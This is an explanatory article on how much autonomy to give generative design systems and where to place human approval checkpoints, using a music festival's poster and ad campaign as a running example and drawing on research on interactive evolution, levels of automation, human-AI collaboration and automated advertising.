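# Autonomy and human control in generative design systems, and when human checkpoints are needed

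## What a generative design system does and what it means to control one

A generative design system is software that produces candidate designs from a brief, a set of rules or a collection of examples. People use these systems to make posters, web pages, advertisements, garments and consumer products. Some run from start to finish on their own, while others stop after every few candidates so that a designer can choose between them, correct them or redirect the process. Most can do either, so whoever sets one up has to decide which parts of the work the software should do alone and where it should wait for a person.

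The idea is older than today's AI models. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, traces one line of it to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 wrote a program that drew branching, insect-like figures and let the viewer pick which ones would breed. Over the next fifteen years, researchers applied the same method to computer graphics, lighting, music, industrial design and the fitting of hearing aids. More recently, models trained on large collections of text and images have let people start from a written request, without a purpose-built drawing program.

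Suppose a music festival has 40 acts, and the organisers want one printed poster and 24 online ad images (eight formats in three languages) for each act, or 1,000 designs in total. They write a single brief with the festival's name, dates, venue and colours, the audience they hope to reach, the minimum size of the sponsors' logos, and a list of things no design may show. A designer who spent half an hour on each design would need 500 hours, so the organisers are considering software.

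### The loop from brief to release

Generative design systems follow the same loop, whatever technique they use. Someone writes a brief, and the system generates a batch of candidates. An evaluator, the person or program that scores, ranks or selects candidates, compares them with the brief. The best candidate either goes forward or goes back for revision, which leads to a new batch. The final step is release, when a design is sent to the printer or the ad network.

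*Are AI tools going to be the new designers?* (Altavilla and Blanco, 2020) uses an earlier model that divides designing into four activities: generate, evaluate, modify and select. Separating evaluation from selection is useful because a program can do either one while a person does the other. For example, measuring that a sponsor's logo on a poster is 10% too small is evaluation, and deciding whether to accept the poster anyway is selection. For the festival, release needs to count as a further stage, because a bad candidate does almost no harm until the public can see it.

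The design space is the set of all designs that the system's rules can produce, and the loop can only find designs within it. If the rules always centre the text, no amount of choosing among candidates will yield a poster with left-aligned text.

### Interactive genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm stores each design as a list of parameters, the genotype, from which a program draws the visible design, the phenotype. It keeps a population of these lists, gives each a fitness score, and builds the next population mostly from those with high scores. In the interactive version, as Takagi defines it, a human user replaces the function that computes fitness. This version suits problems where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for one.

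A poster system from the University of Coimbra shows the mechanics. Rebelo, Fonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Experiments in the Development of Typographical Posters*, divide the page into a grid of 16 by 24 modules and turn each line of supplied text into a text box. The genotype holds a width, a height and a typeface for every box. To create the first population, the program multiplies the length of each line by a random number between 0.25 and 4 to get the width, draws a height of up to half the poster, and picks a typeface at random from a single type family. (The team first loaded several families at once and found the posters crude and disorganised.)

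Two operations produce the next generation. Crossover randomly exchanges parts of two parents' lists, so a child might get the large box for the headliner's name from one poster and the small box for the date from the other. Mutation randomly replaces one value, replaces a whole box, swaps two boxes, or nudges the widths up or down. These operations often wrecked good layouts, so the program also copies the best poster of each generation unchanged into the next. The cycle repeats until a poster reaches the optimal score or a preset number of generations has passed, and the user can start it again if unsatisfied with the result.

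The evaluator in this system is part program and part person. The score has the form

F ≈ 0.33 C + 0.47 D + 0.20 T

where C measures how closely the arrangement of boxes matches a target layout, D measures how well each line of text fits the width of its box, and T measures how close the typefaces come to the width and weight that the user has asked for. The user can adjust that request while the posters evolve.

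In other systems the person chooses directly. Uusitalo and Leppisaari, in *Generative Rules as Design Material*, describe one for knitted garments that shows a designer ten candidates at a time. The designer picks one or more as parents, sets the mutation strength, and can lock either the shape or the pattern so that only the other evolves. Limits on the parameters restrict the search to designs a knitting machine can make. Uusitalo and Leppisaari distinguish three levels of user control: choosing among candidates, steering the search, and rewriting the generating rules.

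Human choice also limits the method. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations, because people tire, and the size of the screen restricts how many candidates they can compare at once. With ten candidates and ten generations, a single run means looking at 100 designs. If the festival ran the process separately for all 1,000 items, somebody would have to look at 100,000. The organisers could instead evolve one layout and let a program fill in the acts, formats and languages. Somebody would then have to look at only 100 designs, but every item would have the same basic layout.

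Another option is to automate the scoring. Rebelo, Merelo and colleagues (2024) propose formulas for scoring a poster's legibility, its visual quality and how well its look conveys the meaning of its text, and use them in an evolutionary system for typographic posters. The formulas replace the human evaluator, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

### Generative-model pipelines

In a generative-model pipeline, a trained model replaces the hand-written drawing rules. For the festival, a language model would typically expand the brief into a detailed instruction for each item, and an image model would render each instruction. An evaluator, either a person or a model acting as an automated judge, would then compare the picture with the brief and list what is wrong, and that list would become part of the next instruction. This cycle would repeat until the evaluator accepts the picture or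 the budget runs out.

The two families can overlap. *SCAPE* (2024) describes a tool for architectural concept images in which the genotype consists of phrases, such as a description of the colour scheme. The user rates the phrases behind the images on the screen. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then writes a blend of the two parents' phrases for each attribute. For example, it might blend "earthy tones with accents of electric lime" and "chrome and electric blue" into earth tones with chrome accents and blue highlights. The program puts both parents' phrases and the blend into a list and draws one at random, so each starts with a chance of one in three. If the user has rated parent 1's phrase as good, the program adds two more copies of it, which raises its chance to three in five. If the user likes both parents' phrases, each has three chances in seven and the blend has one. After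 mutation, the image model DALL·E 3 renders four new candidates, and the loop repeats until the user clicks a button to finish.

A rating in this tool therefore changes the odds of an outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Even a phrase that the user has marked as good drops out of a given child two times in five, before any mutation.

The families differ most in how reliably a person can keep a detail unchanged. In the Coimbra system, the date has its own text box, and no operation alters the wording. An image model that redraws the whole poster when asked to "make the sky darker" can also alter the lettering. A pipeline that uses such a model therefore needs either a check on the text after every revision or a separate program that adds the text to the finished image.

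### Full autonomy, co-creation and the settings between them

A fully autonomous pipeline goes from brief to released design with no human decision in between. People still write the brief and build the system, so "fully autonomous" applies only to the steps between the brief and the release. Automated design agents, which plan and carry out a series of design steps, can work this way. *Designing Posters Towards a Seamless Integration in Urban Surroundings* (Rebelo, Pires and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, nearly autonomous example, an installation in the historic centre of Coimbra that for four weeks generated posters in response to its surroundings.

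In a co-creative system, person and software both change the design or its direction while it is being made. *EvoDesigner* (Lopes, Correia and Machado, 2022) describes an extension for the layout program Adobe InDesign that evolves variations of the layout and style of a designer's own pages. The designer can choose a variation, edit it and continue working.

Many processes fit neither description. If the festival's software makes all 1,000 designs and an organiser then approves or rejects each one, a person decides which designs are released but has shaped none of them. This case doesn't fit well anywhere on a single scale from "manual" to "automatic", and engineers faced the same difficulty long before software designed posters.

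The idea of levels of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its scale has ten steps. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. Further up, it lists options, then narrows them down, then recommends one, then acts on it if the human approves. At the top, it decides and acts without consulting anyone. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that can each have their own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also point out that automation changes the human work that remains. A festival designer who now reviews posters instead of drawing them needs different skills.

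Altavilla and Blanco carried this approach over to design, with a separate scale of five levels for each of their four activities. Their scale also asks who directs an activity, in the sense of setting its objectives, and who executes it. At level 3 the designer directs and the tool executes. At level 4 the roles are reversed, and the designer works within boundaries that the tool sets, as happens when an ad platform's template dictates where the text may go. The scheme is less clear about a very common arrangement, in which a program applies criteria that a person wrote last month and nobody looks at the results. The human direction suggests level 3 and the absence of any interaction suggests level 5. For such cases it is simpler to state, stage by stage, what the person does and what the software does. The festival might choose these settings:

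| Stage | 40 printed posters | 960 ad images |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Designer fixes layout and colours; system draws | System adapts each poster to every format and language |
| Evaluation | Designer compares the candidates | Program checks text, dates and logo size |
| Revision | Designer edits by hand or requests changes | System redraws any image that fails a check |
| Selection | Designer picks one poster per act | System keeps the highest-scoring version |
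| Release | Organiser approves each poster before printing | System publishes; organiser can halt it |

The degree of autonomy differs from row to row and between the two columns, although everything comes from one brief.

### Frequency, effect and the feeling of control

Claims that a person is "in control" of a design system can rest on different facts. One is how often the person intervenes, which can be counted from a log of clicks. But someone can press "approve" 1,000 times without changing the design.

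How much an intervention changes the result is a separate matter. Changing the type family in the brief takes a few seconds and alters all 1,000 designs. Measuring this effect means comparing the released designs with those the system would have produced without the intervention. A genetic algorithm with a fixed random seed allows that comparison directly. Many generative models produce a different picture each time they run, so the comparison requires several runs with the intervention and several without to separate its effect from chance variation. The design of the evaluator also limits how much a person can influence the result. In the Coimbra poster system, users can adjust the preferred typeface as often as they like, but typeface counts for a fifth of the score, so a poster that departs from their wishes can still rank first if its text fits well.

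The control a person feels can differ from both. Someone who drags a slider and sees the picture change may feel in charge even if the change is random. A person who wrote a careful brief may feel uninvolved when the finished posters arrive, although nearly every feature of them follows from the brief. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction about the machine, between its technical autonomy, which is its capacity to operate without direct human intervention, and its perceived agency, which is the extent to which people experience it as an influential partner. Questionnaires can record such perceptions, but they are weak evidence of who determined the design.

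### Checkpoints and monitoring

A human checkpoint is a point where the process waits until a person approves, changes or rejects the work. Under monitoring, the process continues while a person watches and can interrupt it. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts the two at adjacent levels. At the first, the computer acts only if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

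Checkpoints and monitoring differ in practice when nobody responds. If the festival's reviewer falls ill, a checkpoint leaves the designs in a queue and the campaign starts late, while monitoring releases them all, including the one with the wrong date. A checkpoint adds time even when every design is sound. At 30 seconds per design, reviewing 1,000 designs takes a little over eight hours.

Monitoring avoids that delay, but it works only if the person can notice a fault and act on it before it causes harm. A system that publishes one ad every two seconds finishes all 960 in 32 minutes, so someone who takes a lunch break could miss the whole run. The organisers could slow the system down or have it pause after the first 20 ads, though that pause would be a checkpoint.

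A checkpoint can come before the end of the process. An interactive genetic algorithm has one in every generation, because somebody has to pick the parents before the program can breed the next set. The festival could likewise have a person approve the brief or the master layout, then monitor everything after that. How far monitoring can replace approval at the release stage depends partly on the medium. The organisers can withdraw an online ad within minutes, though people may already have seen it, but they have to send someone out to take down a printed poster.

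## Deciding how much of a design job to hand over

Before the festival's organisers configure any software, they have to decide what to delegate. At each stage of the job, it helps to ask whether a program can check the quality of the result, whether someone can undo an error before release, whether the outputs must differ from one another, and whether someone wants to be their author. These four questions are drawn from the research and industry practice described below, but they are not an established or tested method.

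### Four questions for each stage

Software can do the work alone when an automatic check is reliable, repeating it until the result passes. For example, a program can compare the date on a poster with the date in the brief, or measure a sponsor's logo. Whether the poster suits a folk singer is harder to test, so a person should judge matters of taste, or at least look at a sample. Drawing on three decades of building generative design systems, Bentley (2023) warns in *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid* that the design with the best score quite often exploits a loophole in the metric. Someone should look at some of the designs before trusting the scores.

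An error that someone can undo before release wastes only the time needed to redo the work. A clumsy layout among ten candidates does no harm if nobody picks it, but a print run can't be undone. This is a reason to give the system high autonomy early in the process and to put a human checkpoint just before the irreversible step. Shared elements are an exception and need an earlier check, because a wrong date in the master layout would spread to all 1,000 designs. A person should approve that layout before the system copies it.

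Some parts of the festival job need more variety than others. The 24 ad images for one act should look alike, since they are versions of the same ad. The 40 posters should differ enough that people can tell a metal band from a string quartet. A system that makes everything from one brief tends to produce similar designs. A person can counter this by giving each act its own starting idea. Laying the posters side by side also helps, because a reviewer who looks at them one at a time won't see the sameness.

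Finally, someone may want to make the work even if the software could do it. The festival's designer might want credit as the author of the posters, while probably nobody wants that credit for the French version of a banner ad. A person who wants to be the author needs to take part in generating and revising the design, not just approve the finished work.

The table applies the questions to the festival.

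| Step | Can a program check it? | Can someone still undo an error? | Must outputs differ? | Does someone want to be the author? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw poster candidates | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Designer sets layout, colours and an idea per act; system draws |
| Choose one poster per act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Designer chooses |
| Adapt posters into 960 ad images | Mostly | Yes | Only between acts | No | System works alone |
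| Check text, dates and logo sizes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Program checks every design |
| Print the posters | Partly | No | Already settled | No | Organiser approves each one |
| Publish the ads | Mostly | Only by withdrawing the ad | Already settled | No | System publishes; organiser can halt it |

The system can adapt the ad images without supervision partly because the designer has already chosen the posters they come from. If the software chose the posters too, the case for leaving the ads unsupervised would be weaker.

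### Measuring the degree of autonomy

Organisers comparing several products can use the five-level taxonomy by Altavilla and Blanco, from the Politecnico di Torino and Université Grenoble Alpes, to describe how much each one automates. Generation, evaluation, modification and selection are rated separately. At level 1 the designer does everything, and at level 2 the designer does most of the work with some help from the tool. At level 3 the designer directs and the tool executes, and at level 4 these roles are reversed. At level 5 the tool sets the objectives and does the work without a designer.

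One of their worked examples is Karan and Asadi's 2019 system for designing a building's windows. The system learns what customers like, partly by recognising their emotions as they look at different designs. Generation gets level 2 because the designer proposes some of the possible windows. Evaluation gets level 3 because the tool captures customers' reactions automatically but applies them to options the designer framed. Modification also gets level 3, because the tool offers altered versions but stays within the designer's initial solution. Selection reaches level 5 because a mathematical model picks the design that should satisfy customers most.

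Altavilla and Blanco suggest that an overall value could help people compare tools, but a simple average can hide important differences. The window system's levels of 2, 3, 3 and 5 average 3.25. A tool with levels of 5, 3, 3 and 2 would have the same average, although it would generate designs on its own and leave the choice to the designer. These are very different products for the festival, so the four levels are more useful than any single number.

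Altavilla and Blanco applied the taxonomy to only two published tools and state that they have not validated it. It has no level for release, where the festival's most expensive errors would occur. It also describes how much a tool automates without indicating how much the tool should automate.

### How much control existing tools give

*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 papers from 2015 to 2023 on systems for visual art, music, writing, design and performance. In 28 of them, users had no control over the AI's contributions and could not change or remove them. Another 16 gave users limited control, as when a writing tool offers five ways to continue a story and the author must pick one. The remaining 18 gave full control, so users could alter or delete anything.

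A system classed as "no control" can still involve a person working with the software. In one of the drawing systems, the person and the program both add lines and neither can erase any. Improvised music and dance often fall into the same group, because a performer cannot take back a note that a partner has already played. The review also left out tasks with a predefined end goal, and resizing an approved poster into eight ad formats is close to that kind of task. The review's counts are therefore more relevant to the festival's posters than to its ads.

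The same review links control to confidence and a sense of ownership. In a study of a tool for assembling mood boards, 8 of the 16 participants mentioned liking that the AI left decisions to them. Some users of other systems were willing to give up part of a tool's expressive range for more control. In a drawing study, however, software that took the initiative may have kept people, especially novices, from abandoning the task. These findings are mostly reports of how people felt, so they support giving control to someone who wants to be the author but are much weaker evidence that control leads to better designs.

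In *GRAPHIC*, Martins, Martins and Boavida (2025) propose a framework for analysing graphic design tools along three dimensions: how person and computer collaborate, which processes and kinds of input they use, and how the tool handles design principles such as layout, colour and typography. They applied it to 68 research systems published between 2007 and 2024. The user kept the final decision in 50 of these, and user and system had equal control in the other 18.

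A user who makes the final decision may still have little influence over the design. In the most common arrangement, the user asked for a contribution and then accepted or refused it. Only 5 of the 68 systems clearly took account of how the user wanted to apply each design principle, while 39 did so hardly or not at all. Only 8 tried to explain their suggestions. A festival designer who can only accept or refuse suggestions could reject a poster for its cramped layout and then get another cramped one, with no way to change the rule behind it. *Vinci*, a system for advertising posters that Martins and colleagues discuss, gives the user more influence. The user supplies a product image and a slogan, then edits the poster that comes back, and the system updates its other suggestions to match the edits.

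The two reviews are compatible because Singh and colleagues asked whether people could change the AI's contribution, while Martins and colleagues asked who made the final decision. Both questions matter when choosing a tool. Neither review covers the newest systems, and the graphic design review excluded commercial products.

### What happens when people and AI work together

A person and a program together can do worse than one of them would alone, so adding a human does not always help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. Combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone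 (g = −0.23).

The result depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. The gain for creation tasks was based on only 34 results and was not statistically different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Design involves both types, since drawing a poster is a creation task and picking one of ten finished posters is a decision task.

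The effect of combining a human with an AI also depended on which was better alone. Adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 where the human was better, but adding the human lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

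In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Most human checkpoints work this way, so the finding is a reason for caution at the festival. An organiser who can overrule a program that compares dates will probably introduce errors, but a designer who overrules the program by rejecting the poster it ranks highest may well improve the result.

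Most of that research predates today's generative models. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, which comprise 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. On creation tasks, people and AI performed about equally well when each worked alone. The article's text doesn't separately report how combinations compared with the better of the two on those tasks, so the earlier gain of 0.19 remains tentative.

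The update did find better results when people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since the experiments with divided labour may have differed in other ways too. It is still the most useful hint for anyone setting autonomy stage by stage. The festival would do better to give each stage to the designer or the software, whichever is stronger at it, than to have both work on everything.

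### A field experiment with advertisements

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran an experiment much closer to the festival's job. They randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States with either another person or an AI agent, and gave each team 40 minutes to make as many good ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. Each team shared a screen with a chat window, an ad to edit and a set of stock images. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could write and edit text, choose images, generate new ones with DALL·E 3 and send messages. Only humans could submit an ad. The researchers told participants only afterwards whether their partner was human, though most of those with an AI partner guessed.

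The teams made 11,024 ads. People with an AI partner produced 50% more per worker than people paired with another human, or about 5.8 ads each against 3.8. At those rates, two humans together would still make more, about 7.6, so the agent replaced only part of a second worker's output. People with an AI partner also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages, as their job shifted towards giving instructions.

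A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the ads on seven-point scales. Text from the human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than text from the human pairs, but images from the human-AI teams scored 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike, which Ju and Aral measured by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how far it was from its group's average. People who delegated more of the writing to the AI tended to get better text but less variety.

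To test the ads on the public, the researchers ran about 2,000 of them on the social network X in January and February 2025, where people saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. The estimate for click rate is fairly precise and is consistent with the human-AI ads doing anywhere from about 6% worse to 4% better. Ads with better text tended to get more clicks, about 3.5% more for each extra point of rated quality, but the average difference in text quality between the teams was too small for this to show up overall.

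The experiment supports using AI to make more ads of about the same effectiveness. It doesn't show how much of the job to hand over, because no person or AI worked alone. Even the human pairs had some AI help, since they could generate images with DALL·E 3. The participants were members of the public, not professional designers. The disadvantage in images may have disappeared, since both models are more than two years old.

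The loss of variety could matter more in a real campaign than it did here. An agency director quoted in Marketing Brew's *How advertisers are adjusting to Meta’s ad creative diversification best practices* said Meta's ad system treats two videos that differ only in their caption as the same ad, and ranks ads lower if they look like the advertiser's others. A Meta spokesperson declined to describe how the models represent individual ads but confirmed the general advice to diversify. If the agency director is right, 40 near-identical festival ads could reach fewer people than 40 distinct ones.

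### Automating for volume or assisting designers

The strongest argument for automation is the quantity of work. Expansión's *De Google a los agentes de IA* (2026) reports Meta's example of a shop with 10,000 products, whose staff would need a lot of time to prepare pictures, texts and videos of each product for different audiences. Meta proposes that AI make the versions and choose which audience sees each one. According to the company, businesses that followed its AI assistant's recommendations got 5% more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) at the same cost per conversion. Businesses that follow such advice may differ in other ways from those that ignore it, so the advice may not explain the whole increase.

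Producing ads cheaply doesn't guarantee sales. In *What I Learned Spending Thousands on Meta Ads*, Sobrado (2026) describes doing alone what once took dozens of designers. He uses Anthropic's model Claude to produce many ads for his app, which turns running routes into posters, and Meta's system tests them. He spent about $1,700 on ads in the first month and has made about $200 in sales, though results improved as the system gathered data. He concedes that the AI's ads are often unattractive.

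His account also points to a limit on automated selection. According to Meta's guidance, a group of ads that share a budget and audience needs about 50 recorded actions a week for the system to learn whom to show them to. If the festival set up a separate group for each of its 40 acts, it would need about 2,000 actions a week. The organisers could count page visits instead of ticket sales, but that would select for ads that attract visitors, who may not buy tickets.

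On the other side, Bentley, a computer scientist and visiting professor at the design-software company Autodesk, argues that generative design should help people become better designers. He aimed to automate as much as possible until he showed an audience at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler a system that created designs from scratch. The audience applauded, but the car designers were afraid for their jobs. He came to think that software could not replace an experienced designer any time soon and that nobody would want it to. He made this prediction in February 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that it deserves little weight. His view that designing is part of being human doesn't depend on what software can do, but it is a more persuasive reason for a person to design a festival poster than to resize 960 ads.

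Bentley also objects to offering designers too much choice. When he suggested that the artist Gordana Novakovic evolve the shapes of blood cells for an installation, she realised that she might have to look at thousands of options and decided to model the cells in clay instead. He recommends giving designers a few good candidates, or a few settings that always lead to a usable design.

Figma, whose software is widely used for designing apps and websites, takes a similar position with a much more capable tool. In May 2026 it announced an AI agent that works directly on the designer's canvas. According to Fast Company, a designer can select part of a screen and ask for a change in plain language, or have the agent draft several visual directions or adjust the spacing of every progress bar in an app at once. The agent uses the team's own component library, and several agents can work alongside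 several people. Figma's chief design officer, Loredana Crisan, told Fast Company that when an agent does 80% of the work, designers stand out through the last 20%, and that the designer still picks the direction.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their answers, since Meta sells advertising and Figma sells software to design teams. They are also thinking of different jobs. An advertiser with thousands of products can count clicks and drop whatever fails, but a team designing an app can't check as quickly whether the result is coherent, and its users live with mistakes for longer. The festival has both kinds of work, which is a reason to automate the ad versions and assist the designer with the posters.

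### How far automated advertising had gone by late 2026

Meta has automated selection most completely. For each ad space, one model draws up a shortlist from tens of millions of ads and a larger one picks which to show. The company now scores more than a billion ads per second, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*. No person could take part in choices at that speed.

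The wider campaign is nearly as automated. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), advertisers using Meta's Advantage+ products supply an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images and texts, and the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Marketing Dive reported that revenue from Meta's end-to-end AI ad tools, including Advantage+, had reached an annual rate of more than $60 billion by the third-quarter results of 2025. That figure covers spending on automated targeting and placement as well as on generated images, so it doesn't measure how many ads AI designed.

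Generation is catching up. In June 2026 Meta presented a tool that analyses which of an advertiser's ads perform well, generates new ones based on them and repeats the cycle. PPC Land (2026) reports that it learns a brand's identity and tone from its existing ads. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, summed up the advertiser's remaining role as providing context and guidance. The tool was still in testing, with a wider release planned for the following months, and Meta was also testing a way for teams to approve changes inside its software. In October, MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) described marketers using a Meta studio to make versions of a video with different lengths, captions and endings, so a person still directs the variations.

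Another change announced in June would go further by having Meta's AI assemble an ad for each viewer in real time from a product's title, price, description and availability. Nobody can approve such an ad in advance, because it doesn't exist until someone is about to see it. A human checkpoint can cover only the product information and the rules for combining it.

A platform can change an ad without the advertiser's knowledge, as happened to the outdoor retailer REI. PPC Land reports that Meta had automatically enrolled REI in a tool that modifies images with AI, and that an ad with a distorted bicycle ran on Instagram for about a week before the matter became public in June 2026. Even if REI had approved its original picture, it could not have caught the fault that way, because the alteration came later. The festival's organisers therefore have to check the platform's settings as well as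 their own designs. Otherwise they could approve all 960 ad images and the public could still see versions that nobody at the festival has looked at.

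## Setting up the system so that the designer's choices have effect

Once the festival's organisers have decided which stages the designer will direct, the designer needs settings that change the posters as intended. Configuration is everything a user can set about how a system behaves, from a slider or a locked element to the rules that generate the designs. Some of these settings can change the designs much more than others.

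### Three levels of control

Uusitalo and Leppisaari distinguish three levels of agency by what the user acts on. The festival's designer exercises evaluative agency by picking one of ten posters. Telling the system to keep the layout and vary only the colours is traversal agency, because it changes how the system searches. Adding a rule that lets text follow a curve is constitutive agency, because it changes the design space.

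The difference between steering a search and changing the rules comes from a formal account of creativity. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, starts from a universe U that contains every conceivable idea. A set of rules, R, picks out the ideas that count as the kind of thing wanted, such as a poster on the festival's grid. Together these ideas form the conceptual space C, which is the design space in the terms used here. A second set of rules, T, describes how a particular creator gets from one idea to the next, and a third, E, determines which results are valuable. (Uusitalo and Leppisaari write Tc for the rules that Wiggins calls R.)

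Separating the rules (R) from the search method (T) lets us describe cases where the rules allow a design but the search can't find it. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a tune in Bach's style at first sight, with a student attempting it for the first time. Both follow the same rules of harmony, but their techniques let them reach different results.

Uusitalo and Leppisaari use the term "operational region" (O) for the part of the design space that a user has a practical chance of reaching. O ⊆ C ⊆ U, and O can be far smaller than C. A poster system with ten settings and ten values for each can produce 10 billion designs, but someone who looks at ten candidates in each of 80 generations sees only 800. Steering the search changes which 800 designs they see, while changing the rules changes which designs the system can produce.

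The same distinction helps a designer who dislikes everything the system produces. In what Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration, the design space contains nothing valuable, so someone has to change the rules or the standard. In generative uninspiration, the space contains good designs but the search doesn't reach them, so changing the search may be enough. To tell which problem they have, the designer can try to make a good poster by hand using the system's own settings. If they succeed, the problem is in the search, but if they fail after a serious attempt, the rules are probably too narrow.

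### Controls in the knitwear system

The system Uusitalo and Leppisaari describe has controls at all three levels. Its image of each garment is also the specification for knitting. Fixed limits on each setting keep every design knittable, and a second layer of limits comes from the designer's past choices. If a designer keeps choosing dense patterns, the system tries them more often, but sparse ones remain possible.

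The designer can also steer the search directly by setting the mutation strength, which determines how far the next candidates depart from their parents, and by locking the shape or pattern. A focus mode helps refine a design that is nearly right. Normally the system shows a spread of different types, but in focus mode it shows the candidates closest to the chosen parents and relies more on past preferences. It also gives some offspring larger changes to settings that affect the whole garment, such as scale or symmetry.

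A small language model running locally proposes further candidates and gives a short reason for each. It receives a summary of the settings and the history of choices, but no images. Each round includes one candidate meant to reverse the tendencies of the designer's recent choices and favour neglected styles.

These controls all work within a fixed design space, whereas the template image narrows the space itself. Before the session, the designer prepares an image whose colours mark where the program may generate the garment's shape and pattern. The program then applies separate drawing rules to the torso and the hem so that the pattern repeats properly when knitted. The designer can narrow the space this way without programming, but to widen it, someone has to write a new style, which is code that generates patterns.

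The festival's designer would notice this difference if they changed their mind. They can unlock a layout with one click, but if the template has no place for a photograph, no setting will add one.

### What one design session showed

Leppisaari, a professional textile designer, used the system in a single three-hour session to design a garment for a public exhibition. The yarn was scarce because it was made from the wood of a late 17th-century shipwreck. Working with the existing styles, Leppisaari reached a version worth knitting as a prototype by generation 81. Takagi gave 10 or 20 generations as the usual limit, so the limit may depend on how much the person cares about the result.

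The designer then set out to create a new style, a wood-grain pattern disrupted by digital glitches. Turning the idea into working Python code took about ten rounds of changes in Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in language model. The new style had its own settings, including the intensity of the scan lines. It also expanded the design space by adding the first drawing step that alters a pattern after the program has generated it. While working on the code, the designer had to judge whether a pattern that looked interesting on screen would still be legible in knitted fabric.

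This session shows that a designer can change the rules during ordinary work and end up with a garment that a machine can knit. It doesn't show that the new style led to a better garment, because no independent judges compared the results, or that designers would choose to write rules, because the session plan required it. The designer was a co-author who knew the system's purpose, and the other author had built the software, so a designer working alone might have had more trouble. Even with the power to rewrite the rules, the designer wanted "more local control", but the system had no way to edit one small area of a garment.

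Changing the rules can remove a constraint that the design still needs. In an earlier project, described in *Co-creative Product Design with Interactive Evolutionary Algorithms* (Uusitalo, Kantosalo and colleagues, 2022), Uusitalo designed a plywood lamp over 11 weeks. Uusitalo repeatedly generated a few populations, saw the limits of what the settings could produce and revised the settings. This led to useful additions, such as wavy ribs inspired by a television programme about whales. But in the third week Uusitalo wrote a new set of rules to allow more variety and found, after a few hours, that it produced surfaces curved in two directions at once, which plywood can't form. The old rules had prevented such surfaces, but Uusitalo had forgotten the reason for those rules.

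The festival would have the same problem if a new poster style left no room for the sponsors' logos. Whoever changes the rules should therefore run a batch of designs through all the existing checks before using the new version.

### Goals, examples and editable reasoning

Engineering software usually takes goals and constraints as input. For a metal bracket, an engineer might enter the loads it must bear and the space it may occupy, then set the lightest shape as the goal. In Wiggins's terms, the constraints narrow the design space and the goal defines what is valuable.

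This works less well for appearance. Saadi and Yang (2023), in *Observations on the Implications of Generative Design Tools on Design Process*, interviewed six designers from architecture, industrial design and mechanical engineering. Their tools typically had no direct way to specify appearance, but all six designers considered it. One cut a generated part in half, mirrored it to make it symmetrical and fed it back in as the starting shape. The result was more complex, and the designer liked it better. Another adjusted the settings to make the part more beautiful while still satisfying the constraints.

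Workarounds like these suggest that the configuration lacks a setting the designer needs. They also favour experienced users, so how much of the design space is within reach depends on the user as well as the software. Saadi and Yang found that experts could predict what a given set-up would produce and controlled the look by choosing inputs cleverly. Only one of the six was a novice, so the comparison is weak, but it fits Wiggins's point about the organists.

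Examples can convey a look that is hard to express in numbers. *Beyond Generation* (Kawa, 2026) describes a picture-book system built on about 200 of the illustrator's earlier works. Its interface has checkboxes for elements such as theme and colour, and numerical controls for the style references it passes to the image model Midjourney v6. The system generates batches of variations in the background while the illustrator compares the results.

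With this system, a book of 15 illustrations took 320.4 hours, compared with 2,162.8 hours for an earlier book drawn by hand. The main illustration stage fell from 1,203.6 hours to 1.2. However, Kawa then spent 235 hours finishing the pictures by hand, including 72 hours making the style consistent from page to page and 61 on story continuity. The reference works provided a good starting point but didn't keep the style consistent. At almost 16 hours per picture, finishing 40 festival posters to the same standard would take more than 600 hours, compared with 500 hours to make all 1,000 designs by hand at half an hour each.

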